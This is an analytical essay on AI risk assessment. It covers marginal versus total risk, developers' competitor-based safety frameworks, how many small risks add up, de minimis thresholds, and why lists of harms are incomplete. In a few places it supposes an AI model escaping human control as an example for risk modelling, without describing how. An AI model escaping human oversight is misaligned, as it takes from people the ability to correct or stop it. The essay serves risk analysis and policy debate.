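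Comparing two systems can also be easier than measuring the risk of either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. These organisations often cannot check whether the results of the existing process or the AI are correct, because outcomes take years to appear or are never learned. The existing process may be considered safe only by convention. A direct comparison may then be the best evidence available.

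But many comparisons yield a ratio, whereas marginal risk is a difference. Suppose an experiment shows that a model doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen, and that this doubles the risk of an epidemic. The model then adds 0.001 percentage points if the baseline risk was 0.001%, but a full percentage point if it was 1%. So an assessor still needs a rough idea of the absolute risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert advice, and then works out how much the models add. It notes that this works differently in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, because there is no baseline without AI. One could set the baseline at zero, in which case the marginal risk of having AI at all is the whole risk.

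### From open models to developers' policies

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy during a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Critics feared that open models would help people make weapons, while defenders replied that much of the same information was already on the internet. In a 2024 paper that Williams and colleagues cite, Kapoor, Bommasani and others proposed asking how much open models add to the risk from existing technology. They found that research at the time was mostly insufficient to answer this question.

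The question was an improvement because it gave both sides something to measure, but progress on measuring it has been slow. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools. The framework proposes intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. Under this rule, if the best closed models improve, an open model could move from intensive testing to lighter measures without becoming any less capable.

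Developers now apply similar reasoning to each other. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm the release, announce the adjustment publicly and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach.

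Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency. By May 2025, the company said it might also do so if a competitor passed the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate. Holden Karnofsky emphasises in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

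The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a practical argument for this flexibility. It says that a fixed historical baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. If customers then move to a less careful competitor, the careful developer's restraint may even increase total risk.

### Ten developers who each add nothing

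Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1% if nobody releases a certain kind of model and 11% if at least one developer does. One model gives attackers everything they need, so further releases make no difference. Ten developers release such models.

Given the other nine releases, each developer's own release adds no risk, because the risk is 11% with or without it. The ten marginal risks therefore sum to zero, even though the developers have together raised the risk by ten percentage points.

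Comparing each release with a world that has no such models leads to the opposite error, because each developer then appears to add ten points, for a total of 100. A more sensible method averages each developer's contribution over every order in which the ten could have released their models. Each developer comes first in one-tenth of the orders and adds ten points only then, so its average contribution is one point and the ten contributions add up to the correct total of ten. This could be a fair way to set a fee or share out blame, but it doesn't measure the effect of one developer withdrawing alone, which is still zero.

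The marginal risk of zero also depends on the other releases being certain. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody else will release such a model, its own release adds ten points in that case and nothing otherwise, so its expected marginal risk is 0.10 × 10 = 1 point. If all ten developers go ahead only because each expects the others to, their expectations cause the releases that seem to excuse each developer's own.

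Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If ten equally capable models are available, none of them meets this condition, however dangerous they are as a group.

A commenter on *Marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a less extreme example in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI built decides the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The probability of catastrophe is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and about 89.3% with three. The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points to an already very high risk, while the first adds 72.

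The post argued that, with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk should naively be a third to a tenth of the total. Its author now concedes that this overestimates the marginal risk, both because one disaster may be enough and because developers use similar technology, so their systems may all be safe or all be unsafe. This strengthens the wider case against marginal risk, because the more the developers' risks overlap, the less each one adds, and the easier it is for all of them to pass a marginal test while the total risk stays unacceptable.

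### Whether marginal risk should be the standard

A developer who lowers its safeguards because a competitor has weak ones usually adds some risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the total risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. But an attacker may know only the famous model, or may combine two models with different strengths.

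Accidents fit the ten-developer example even less well. If ten chatbots each give wrong doses to ten different families a year, 100 families are affected. Withdrawing one chatbot will protect its ten families unless they switch to an equally bad one. Williams and colleagues likewise expect harm to users' mental health to grow with the number of people exposed. They also suggest that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the probability.

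Even when the conditions hold, a company would struggle to show that they do. It would need to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, and some of that information may be secret. Companies are not always sure even about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model required them. Competitive pressure also gives a company an incentive to believe that its competitor is careless.

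The baseline for measuring a model's added risk can rise as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a *pre-AI baseline*, such as the technology of 2023, with a *post-AI baseline*, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to add up to one percentage point of risk. If each model adds the full point, the second already exceeds the limit under a pre-AI baseline, but under a post-AI baseline ten successive models can raise the risk from 1% to 11% without breaking the rule. *Marginal risk is bs* warns that a developer can also turn a prohibited five-point increase into five permitted one-point increases by releasing its improvements in smaller steps.

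*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use many baselines, including human performance, earlier technology, their own previous models and their competitors' models. Most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

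OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor partly guards against a race to the bottom. If every company kept such a promise, none would let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful developer. But they could all let them fall to just above that level, so one reckless company could lower the standard for the whole industry.

There is also the moral objection that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. The LessWrong post imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. Its conduct would not become acceptable if another laboratory were just as careless. However, this example supports the objection less than it seems to, because two such laboratories create almost twice the risk of one, so both are unacceptable even when judged by marginal risk.

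A better example comes from Williams and colleagues. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single company could have saved him by taking precautions on its own. Each can therefore say that its conduct made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. This seems right, at least for companies that could have taken precautions and chose not to. But it is a judgement about responsibility, and a company can be responsible for a share of a harm that it could not have prevented.

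Developers can avoid much of the trouble by reporting the total risk along with the difference they make. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Anthropic's new Risk Reports as meant to be candid about models that pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk. In the ten-developer case, an honest developer would report a total risk of 11%, attribute ten points of it to models like its own, and add that withdrawing alone would change the risk by zero. The zero is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to withdraw alone, but it is no reason to refuse an agreement under which all ten withdraw. A government that can stop all ten should base its decision on the ten points.

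## Whether many low risks make a low total risk

Developers usually estimate the total risk of releasing a model by listing the ways the release could cause harm and judging each one separately. Even if every risk on the list is low, the total may not be, because the list may leave something out. If the list is complete, whether low individual risks make a low total depends on the definition of risk.

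### Checklist reasoning and its uses

Ebert and colleagues set out checklist reasoning as follows:

1. The risk of P is low.
2. The risk of Q is low.
3. So the risk of "P or Q" is low.

"P or Q" is true if at least one of the two is true. In one example, someone worries about being late for a meeting. A friend points out that only a breakdown or a traffic jam could make her late. The car is fairly new and was just serviced, and the roads are usually quiet at that hour, so the friend tells her the risk of being late is low. Most people would readily accept this.

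Regulators rely on something similar when they set a *de minimis* threshold, a level of risk below which they ignore a possible harm. According to Ebert and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to do this explicitly, in the 1960s. The aim is to save time and money for larger risks. But a regulator that takes no measures against P and none against Q has taken none against "P or Q". If the risk of "P or Q" is above the threshold, the regulator has ignored a risk that the policy requires it to examine.

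A volume from the US National Academies gives the example of chemicals in drinking water. There may be hundreds of them, each with a yearly cancer risk of no more than one in ten million. Five hundred such chemicals could together carry a risk of up to one in 20,000. In a country of 300 million people, that could mean 15,000 cancers a year, although each chemical causes at most 30.

Criminal courts also seem to use checklist reasoning. To prove theft in many jurisdictions, the prosecution has to show that the defendant took someone's property, meant to deprive the owner of it permanently and did not have the owner's permission. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt for each element. If the evidence leaves a 5% doubt about each one, and the doubts are independent, the probability that the defendant is innocent is about 14%. A juror who would never convict with a 14% doubt about one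 element may convict here without noticing the total.

Ebert and colleagues accept that both practices may need reform. They also see the practices as a good reason to look for a notion of risk that makes sense of them.

### Twenty harms at 1% each

On the probabilistic account, checklist reasoning is invalid, as rolling a die shows. The probability of a 5 is 1/6 and the probability of a 6 is 1/6, but the probability of a 5 or a 6 is 1/3. If a risk counts as low when it is no higher than 1/5, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The general rule is:

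Pr(P or Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q) − Pr(P and Q)

The subtraction is needed because adding the first two probabilities counts the cases in which both P and Q happen twice.

Suppose a developer lists twenty serious harms that might follow from releasing a model for a year, each with a probability of 1%. If the harms are independent, the probability that none of them occurs is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times. The probability of at least one is therefore:

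1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

So there is about an 18% chance of serious harm, although no single harm has more than a 1% chance.

If each of twenty harms has a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the total risk, meaning the chance that at least one occurs, is at most 20%, the sum of their probabilities. Among 10,000 equally likely versions of the year, each harm occurs in 100, so at most 2,000 contain any harm. The total is exactly 20% only if no two harms can occur together, for example because the developer would withdraw the model after the first one. Otherwise, the sum counts some versions more than once, and the total is lower. If the same 100 versions contain all twenty harms, the total is 1%.

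Shared causes can bring the total close to this lower limit. Suppose all twenty harms can occur only if the same safeguard fails. The safeguard has a 2% chance of failing, and if it does, each harm has an independent 50% chance of occurring. Each harm still has a probability of 1%, but the probability that at least one occurs is now just under 2%.

As with the model that might have a hidden flaw, both releases have the same expected number of harms (0.2 here), but a shared cause makes the harms more likely to occur together. The chance of ten or more harms in the same year is about 1.2% with the shared safeguard and less than one in 100 trillion if the harms are independent. A developer who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one harm and hugely underestimate the chance of many in the same year.

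Overlap also partly justifies the courts' approach. If all three elements of the theft depend on the word of the shop's owner, the main doubt about each is that the owner is lying, so the total doubt may be barely more than 5%. But if one element depends on a blurred video, another on a text message and the third on the owner's memory, the doubts may well add up to nearly 15%.

### Safety from each danger and from all of them

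Checklist reasoning is valid on the modal account. Take the closest possible world in which P or Q happens. Since at least one of them happens there, this world cannot be closer than both the closest world with P and the closest world with Q. It cannot be more distant than either, because any world with P or with Q is a world with "P or Q". In terms of ranks, where a lower number means a closer world and so a higher risk:

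κ(P or Q) = the lower of κ(P) and κ(Q)

The risk of "P or Q" is therefore the risk of P or the risk of Q, whichever is higher. The proof for the normic account is the same, with "most normal" in place of "closest". Both proofs work for any number of harms, so if each of the twenty is low risk on either account, the risk that at least one occurs is low too. By contrast, the probability that at least one harm occurs equals the probability of the most probable harm only if the others never occur without it.

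*Probability and Danger* (Williamson, 2009) considers how small risks can add up to a large one, mainly because of what this seems to imply about knowledge. Suppose a historian has written a book containing 300 independent statements, each with a 99% probability of being true. There is about a 95% chance that at least one is false. She seems to know each statement but not to know that they are all true, even if she carefully deduces this from the individual statements. Williamson defends the principle that competent deduction extends knowledge, and argues that we can keep it without giving up most everyday knowledge.

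He does this by comparing knowledge with safety, which he models with close possible worlds. A person is safe from a danger only if it happens in no close world. If no close world contains the first danger and none contains the second, then no close world contains either, so a person who is safe from each danger is safe from all of them. The same applies to the danger of being wrong. Williamson accepts the surprising consequence that in extreme cases people can know things that are objectively improbable. The historian might know that her whole book is true even though the probability of that is only 5%.

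The difficulty for a developer is knowing that it is safe from each danger. A 1% probability does not establish this, because an improbable event, such as a lottery win, can still be close. Williamson also holds that safety is factive, meaning that if someone is safe from a danger, it does not happen. So if any of the twenty harms is going to occur, the developer is not safe from it now. If the harms are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one will occur, so the probability that the developer is safe from all twenty is at most 82%. On this account, safety from each danger does mean safety from all of them, but the developer's uncertainty about whether it is safe still grows with the number of dangers.

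### The dice bets

*A unified theory of risk*, by Hirvelä and Niall Paterson, rejects checklist reasoning because risks can add up. Jani and Leinonen each bet on the roll of a fair die. Jani has to buy a Big Mac if the die lands on 6, while Leinonen has to buy one if it lands on 5 or 6. Leinonen is at greater risk of losing. But a world where the die lands on 5 is as close as one where it lands on 6, and a 5 is as normal as a 6, so the two bets are equally risky on the modal and normic accounts.

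Hirvelä and Paterson argue that restricting the inference to low risks does not help, because the modal and normic accounts make checklist reasoning valid regardless of how low the risks are. On these accounts, if P and Q both have a risk of n, then "P or Q" also has a risk of n, whatever n is, so risks do not add up.

Their own theory makes risk depend on how many possible worlds contain the harm and on how similar those worlds are to the actual one. Each world gets a similarity score above 0 and up to 1, and the actual world scores 1. The risk of P is then:

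R(P) = total score of the worlds where P is true ÷ total score of all worlds

In one of their examples, five worlds have similarity scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 3. A harm that occurs only in the two worlds with scores of 0.7 has a risk of 1.4/3, or about 0.47. A harm that occurs only in the two least similar worlds has a risk of 0.6/3, or 0.2. Each harm occurs in two of the five worlds, so giving every world equal weight would put both risks at 0.4.

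A second model shows why checklist reasoning fails under this theory. The total risk is divided among five worlds, with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. One harm occurs only in a world with a share of 0.2, and another only in a world with a share of 0.1. Suppose a risk is low if it is at most 0.2. Each harm is then low risk, but the risk that one or the other occurs is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is not low.

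Hirvelä and Paterson still allow people to ignore small risks, but only for practical reasons. A law firm deciding whether to accept a client may consider only some of the known risks because considering them all would take too much work, though its assessment will be worse as a result. This seems right for law firms, but a developer could not use the same reasoning to defend a low total, because treating twenty risks of 1% as zero does not reduce the total risk.

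### Smith's reply

Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, defends the normic account with one change. Under the original account, no event could be riskier than one that would be perfectly normal. This had some odd results. For example, the risk of a fair coin landing heads was as high as the risk of it landing heads or tails, although only the second is certain.

Smith adds a second half to the scale. An event ranks above the midpoint if its failure to happen would need special explanation. To calculate an event's score, Smith sorts worlds into nested groups, starting with the most normal worlds and adding less normal ones at each step. The score is the number of groups in which the event happens in every world, minus the number in which it happens in none. At the midpoint, 0, neither the event nor its absence would need more explanation than the other.

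This stops the generalised version of checklist reasoning from working for high risks. Suppose a driver sets out on a long trip with the petrol gauge near empty and a pressure reading that suggests a slow leak in one tyre. If she does not run out of petrol, that needs an explanation, such as a faulty gauge, and so does her not getting a flat tyre. Avoiding both problems would need two explanations, so the risk that something goes wrong is higher than either risk alone. Below the midpoint, the old rule still applies. If running out of petrol and getting a flat tyre would each be highly abnormal, then so would having at least one of these problems, because that can happen only if one of the highly abnormal events does.

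The change does not affect the dice bets. A 5, a 6 and "5 or 6" all score 0, so Leinonen is still at no greater normic risk than Jani. Smith accepts this. He agrees that probabilities add up and that probability is one legitimate way to think about risk, but says that requiring risks to add up on every account comes close to assuming that the normic account is wrong.

His claim is defensible as an account of what "risk" means, but it is harder to see how it helps someone who has to pay for a bet. If a Big Mac costs $6, Jani's expected loss is $1 and Leinonen's is $2, so Leinonen should be willing to pay about twice as much to get out of his bet. A measure that gives both bets the same score does not reflect this difference.

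### Is the unified theory just probability?

Smith also argues that the unified theory may have the same problems as the probabilistic account because the two are so similar. Unified risk scores follow the standard rules of probability. They are never negative, something true in every world has a score of 1, and if two events cannot occur together, the score for one or the other occurring is the sum of their scores. So if exactly one of n equally risky possibilities must happen, each has a risk of 1/n, just as it has a probability of 1/n.

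Smith's main example involves a large pile of revolvers with only one bullet among them. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With a million six-chamber revolvers, the probability of death is one in six million. Smith thinks the man's behaviour is abhorrent because it imposes a high risk, however large the pile. The normic account supports this, since the bullet has to be somewhere and no special explanation would be needed if it were in the chamber that fires. On the unified theory, the risk is one in six million if all the chambers are equally risky. If the bullet's actual location gets extra weight and the gun does not fire, the risk to the victim is even lower.

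The lottery bomb raises the same problem. Pritchard judges it riskier than the coincidence bomb no matter how many outcomes the lottery has. But on the unified theory, adding outcomes to the lottery reduces the risk of each one, so if the lottery is large enough, the lottery bomb is less risky than the coincidence bomb.

Hirvelä and Paterson anticipate the objection that their theory is really a theory of probability. They reply that it also requires closer worlds to have more weight, which the rules of probability do not. They think this gives a principled way to set the probabilities a person should start with before considering particular evidence.

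That difference is real, but it does little to answer Smith. Someone who rejects the probabilistic account because of the revolvers has almost the same reason to reject the unified theory. But the revolvers may not be a good reason to reject either. People may condemn the man for aiming a gun at a stranger for no good purpose, rather than for the size of the risk. If so, a probabilist can agree that his behaviour is abhorrent and still call the risk tiny.

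The theory also has a form of the asbestos problem, because a developer does not know whether its safeguard fails in the actual world. To use the theory, the developer would have to estimate how likely each possible world is to be the actual one, so it would still need ordinary probabilities. On both theories, low risks can add up to a high one, so a developer cannot infer a low total from twenty low risks.

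### Ignoring small risks without adding them

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith gives a reason to want a threshold despite these problems. A stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if refused. The threat is absurd, but suppose it has a one in a billion chance of being real, and the strike would kill several billion people. The expected number of deaths from keeping the wallet is then several, so a person who tries to minimise expected harm has to hand it over. Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold avoids this result.

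A probability threshold can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts, depending on how the risks are grouped. Smith imagines that one in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in its walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown. If he drills, he has a one in 20,000 chance of releasing each kind of dust. With a threshold of one in 15,000, he may ignore both risks if he lists them separately. If he lists them together as "asbestos dust", the chance is one in 10,000 and he has to consider it. He could even describe every possible result of drilling in such detail that each falls below the threshold, leaving him nothing to base a decision on.

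A developer could do the same with a list of harms. If the developer ignores any risk below 1%, it can divide an 8% risk of serious fraud into ten kinds of fraud at 0.8% each and ignore all ten. Calculating expected harm avoids this problem, because ten kinds of fraud at 0.8% contribute as much as one category at 8% if they are equally severe and cannot occur together.

Smith proposes ignoring outcomes based on how abnormal they are instead of how improbable they are. Dividing a highly abnormal outcome into several kinds then doesn't affect whether someone may ignore it, because each kind is at least as abnormal as the whole, and at least one is exactly as abnormal. This removes the inconsistency. It also lets the person keep his wallet, since it would take a great deal to explain how a stranger had the power to start a nuclear war.

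*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that a theory of how people should decide should not include a threshold below which risks can be ignored, because such a threshold either recommends ignoring things nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable for ordinary people with limited information. As an example of the first problem, if a policy will certainly kill one of ten million people, each person's risk is only one in ten million, which many thresholds would allow a government to ignore.

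They later objected that Smith's version lets people ignore extremely severe outcomes. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, agrees that it does and thinks this is correct. On his view, someone choosing between two grocery shops may ignore the chance that driving to one will cause a collision with a diplomat's car and then nuclear war. He adds that people may also choose by ordinary expected utility, which takes every outcome into account.

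Letting people choose between ignoring abnormal risks and calculating expected harm is reasonable when they are buying groceries, but it would be a poor rule for AI developers. A developer may ignore a catastrophe if it is abnormal enough, even when calculating the expected harm might rule out the release. A company that wants to go ahead could choose the method that permits it, while the people who would bear the harm have no say in the choice.

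### Which account suits a decision to release

Judging each harm to be low risk supports judging the whole release to be low risk if "risk" means modal or normic risk, but not if it means probability or unified risk. An assessor who calls each harm low risk because it has a 1% probability, and then combines these verdicts as if they were about normalcy, has changed the meaning of "low".

Probability seems the better choice for a release, for much the same reason as for Edinburgh's marathon. If fifty developers each release a model with the twenty independent harms, about nine of the releases should lead to serious harm, even though every harm may need a special explanation, such as an undetected fault. A government preparing for these harms needs to know how many such releases to expect. A developer needs to know that its own release has an 18% chance of serious harm to decide whether the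 benefits justify that risk.

The case for the normic account is stronger when nobody has good probabilities. An assessor may know only that a harm would require two separate safeguards to fail, and any figure she gives may be little better than a guess. But the need for both to fail is a reason to think the probability is low, and she can use it to set a rough upper limit. If she cannot tell whether the probability is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million, she does not know enough to say that twenty such harms are a low risk together.

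Ebert and colleagues mention that probabilists could defend checklists by arguing that the separate risks are often so low that even their total counts as low. The worried traveller is probably an example, since a 0.1% chance of a breakdown and a 1% chance of a traffic jam give at most a 1.1% chance of being late.

A developer can ensure that the defence applies by setting the limit for the total risk first. If it will accept at most a 5% chance of serious harm and has twenty harms on its list, it can limit the probability of each to 0.25%. The chance that at least one of them occurs is then no more than 5%, however the harms are related, because it cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. A harm that is difficult to prevent can have a higher limit if others have lower ones. If the developer adds another twenty harms, it has to lower the limits to keep the same total.

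This method can be too strict when harms share a cause. In the example with the shared safeguard, every harm exceeds the 0.25% limit, although the total risk is under 2% and the developer will accept 5%. But a limit on the chance of any serious harm does not depend on how many people are hurt. Suppose each of the twenty harms would kill 100 people. Both releases then have an expected toll of 20 deaths, but the one with the shared safeguard has a 1.2% chance of killing at least 1,000. The developer would need a separate limit for disasters of that size, and would have to consider what could make many of the harms happen together to check whether it meets that limit.

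## What a list of harms can leave out

A limit on total risk protects people only if the developer's list includes the harms that occur. A developer may estimate the risks of twenty listed harms correctly and keep their total below 5%, but a twenty-first harm that nobody had thought of could still injure thousands of people.

### Risk as a table of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turned the practice of listing harms into a definition. They start from a course of action and ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s gets a row in a table, along with its probability p and the damage x it would do. The risk is the set of all these triplets:

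R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

On this definition, the risk of an activity is a list of events, each with a probability and a severity. Each event, or "scenario", is a category, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and the categories must not overlap. Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, instead of multiplying each probability by its severity. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of killing 1,000 people, a 1% chance of killing ten and a 5% chance of killing one. The chance of at least 1,000 deaths is then 0.1%, the chance of at least ten is 1.1%, and the chance of at least one is 6.1%.

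The table can contain only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. Critics of the 1975 American reactor safety study objected that the full list is infinite, so every analysis is incomplete, and they worried about whatever the analysts had missed. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about risk analysis but deny that it is an argument against reactors, because any alternative will have unlisted scenarios too. That reply works only if people understand the alternatives about equally well. A company choosing between a new model and last year's has a year of experience with the old one, so unlisted harms should count more heavily against the new one.

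### A row for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick propose adding one more row, "other", for every scenario that is not on the list. This makes the list logically complete and replaces a vague worry with a definite question about what probability to give the new row. They point out that analysts always have some evidence about this, because no such scenario has happened yet, or it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, determines how much this evidence should change the probability.

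An invented example shows how this works. An assessor thinks that the yearly chance of a serious unlisted harm from a certain kind of model is either 10% or 0.1%, and she gives each possibility half her confidence. To begin with, her estimate for the coming year is about 5%. Then 20 such models each go a year without an unlisted harm. This record has a probability of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 if the yearly chance is 10%, and 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98 if it is 0.1%. Her confidence in the higher figure falls to:

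(0.5 × 0.12) ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.11

Her estimate for the next year is about 1.2%. A colleague who began with 90% confidence in the higher figure reaches about 5.3% from the same record, without making a mistake. After 1,000 years of use without an incident, they would agree on roughly 0.1%, but nobody has a record that long for a new kind of model.

A worse problem is that the "other" row never contains a harm that has already happened, because the assessor moves each unlisted harm to the list once it occurs. Suppose a team has written a new list every January for ten years, and in three of those years a serious harm occurred that was not on that year's list. This year's list includes all three harms, so the "other" row shows no harms in ten years. But the team's lists missed a serious harm in three years out of ten, which is much better evidence of how likely the new list is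 to miss one. The team can use this evidence only if it has kept its old lists.

Another method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses a log of incidents. If the log contains 100 incidents, and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12%. This estimate assumes that new incidents arise in much the same way as old ones. It also depends on how narrow the categories are, because if they are narrow enough, every incident is the only one of its kind.

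Even a good estimate of how often surprises occur leaves out the last part of the triplet, the consequences. Kaplan and Garrick discuss the frequency of the extra row, but the next surprise could be a rash of wrong doses or an epidemic. An assessor who cannot say what is in the category has little basis for judging how much damage it would do. *How Many Alternatives? (2009)* describes the general problem that standard probability assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, when in practice such lists are often incomplete or open to dispute.

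### The car that will not start

People also seem to be bad at filling in this row. The main evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those causes into more specific ones. The paper's tree showed why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main figures.

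The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to estimate how many delays each cause accounted for. One group of 93 saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named causes probably did not cover all the possibilities.

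The group that saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to "other" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. People who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other". They attributed 14% to it, and they attributed 43.2% to the battery, compared with 26.4% in the full-tree group. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

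| Who answered | Missing branches | Given to "other" | Share the full tree implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics did a little better than that. When these branches were absent, students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "other", while the mechanics moved about 41%. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject are less biased, though they still adjust too little.

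These experiments compared people's answers with those of others who saw the full tree, not with repair records, so the results show that answers depend on the diagram but not which answers are closest to the truth. People could also reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree had included the most important causes, which would justify giving less to "other". But that assumption makes an incomplete list dangerous, because a company's directors may well make it about the list their safety staff give them.

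In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also judged starting failures less likely overall. So an omission can lower the estimate of total risk as well as distort each branch's share of it.

### The same event in other words

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains results of this kind by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people usually judge the longer description to be more probable. Breaking up a category like this is called *unpacking*. Unpacking the alternatives to an outcome lowers the probability people assign to that outcome.

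Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put "none of the above" at 50% on average. The other half had the same list with appendicitis and two other diagnoses added. The added diagnoses and "none of the above" together cover exactly what "none of the above" covered on the short list, but the second group gave them a total of 69%. That group put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

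The opposite error appeared when doctors considered one outcome at a time. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University about a man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of them for the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving it, live for between one and ten years, or live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Merely being the subject of the question did not seem to inflate an outcome. When medical students judged only whether another such patient would survive his stay or die during it, the two averages came to 99%. (Pairs of opposites do not always behave so well; Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%.)

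A team that assigns one specialist to each listed harm may therefore overestimate them all, as the physicians in Tel Aviv did, while harms that nobody listed get too little probability. How the list divides up harms also affects the estimates. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of the tree into two made it seem more important. According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, people probably begin by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little, and even leading experts in decision analysis do this. If a developer lists nine kinds of misuse and a single row for accidents, misuse starts with 90% of the probability only because someone divided it more finely.

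Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities that are about equally specific. This is good advice for AI assessors too, but it helps only with possibilities they can name, as any of the doctors could have named appendicitis.

### Severe uncertainty

A general-purpose model has no fixed job and no long record, unlike a car, which has one job and which mechanics have been repairing for over a century. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, uses such models as its main example of *severe uncertainty*, in which nobody can meaningfully quantify the uncertainty. Someone who rolls a fair die knows every possible outcome and its probability, but under severe uncertainty people may know some of the outcomes without knowing the probabilities, or may be unable to anticipate even the outcomes.

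Zanotti and colleagues divide risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (the people and things it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would affect them). Before an earthquake, an engineer can count the buildings in a town and inspect their walls. Before the release of a general-purpose model, all three are uncertain because nobody knows everything people will do with it. In their example, once a model can write code, it is easy to foresee that someone will get round its safeguards and use it to write malware, but they do not see how anyone could put a probability on this before large numbers of people use the model.

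Kaplan and Garrick take almost the opposite view. They treat a probability as a state of confidence, which anyone can calibrate against a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. They think people who refuse to use probability because they lack data misunderstand its purpose, since without data, there is nothing else to use.

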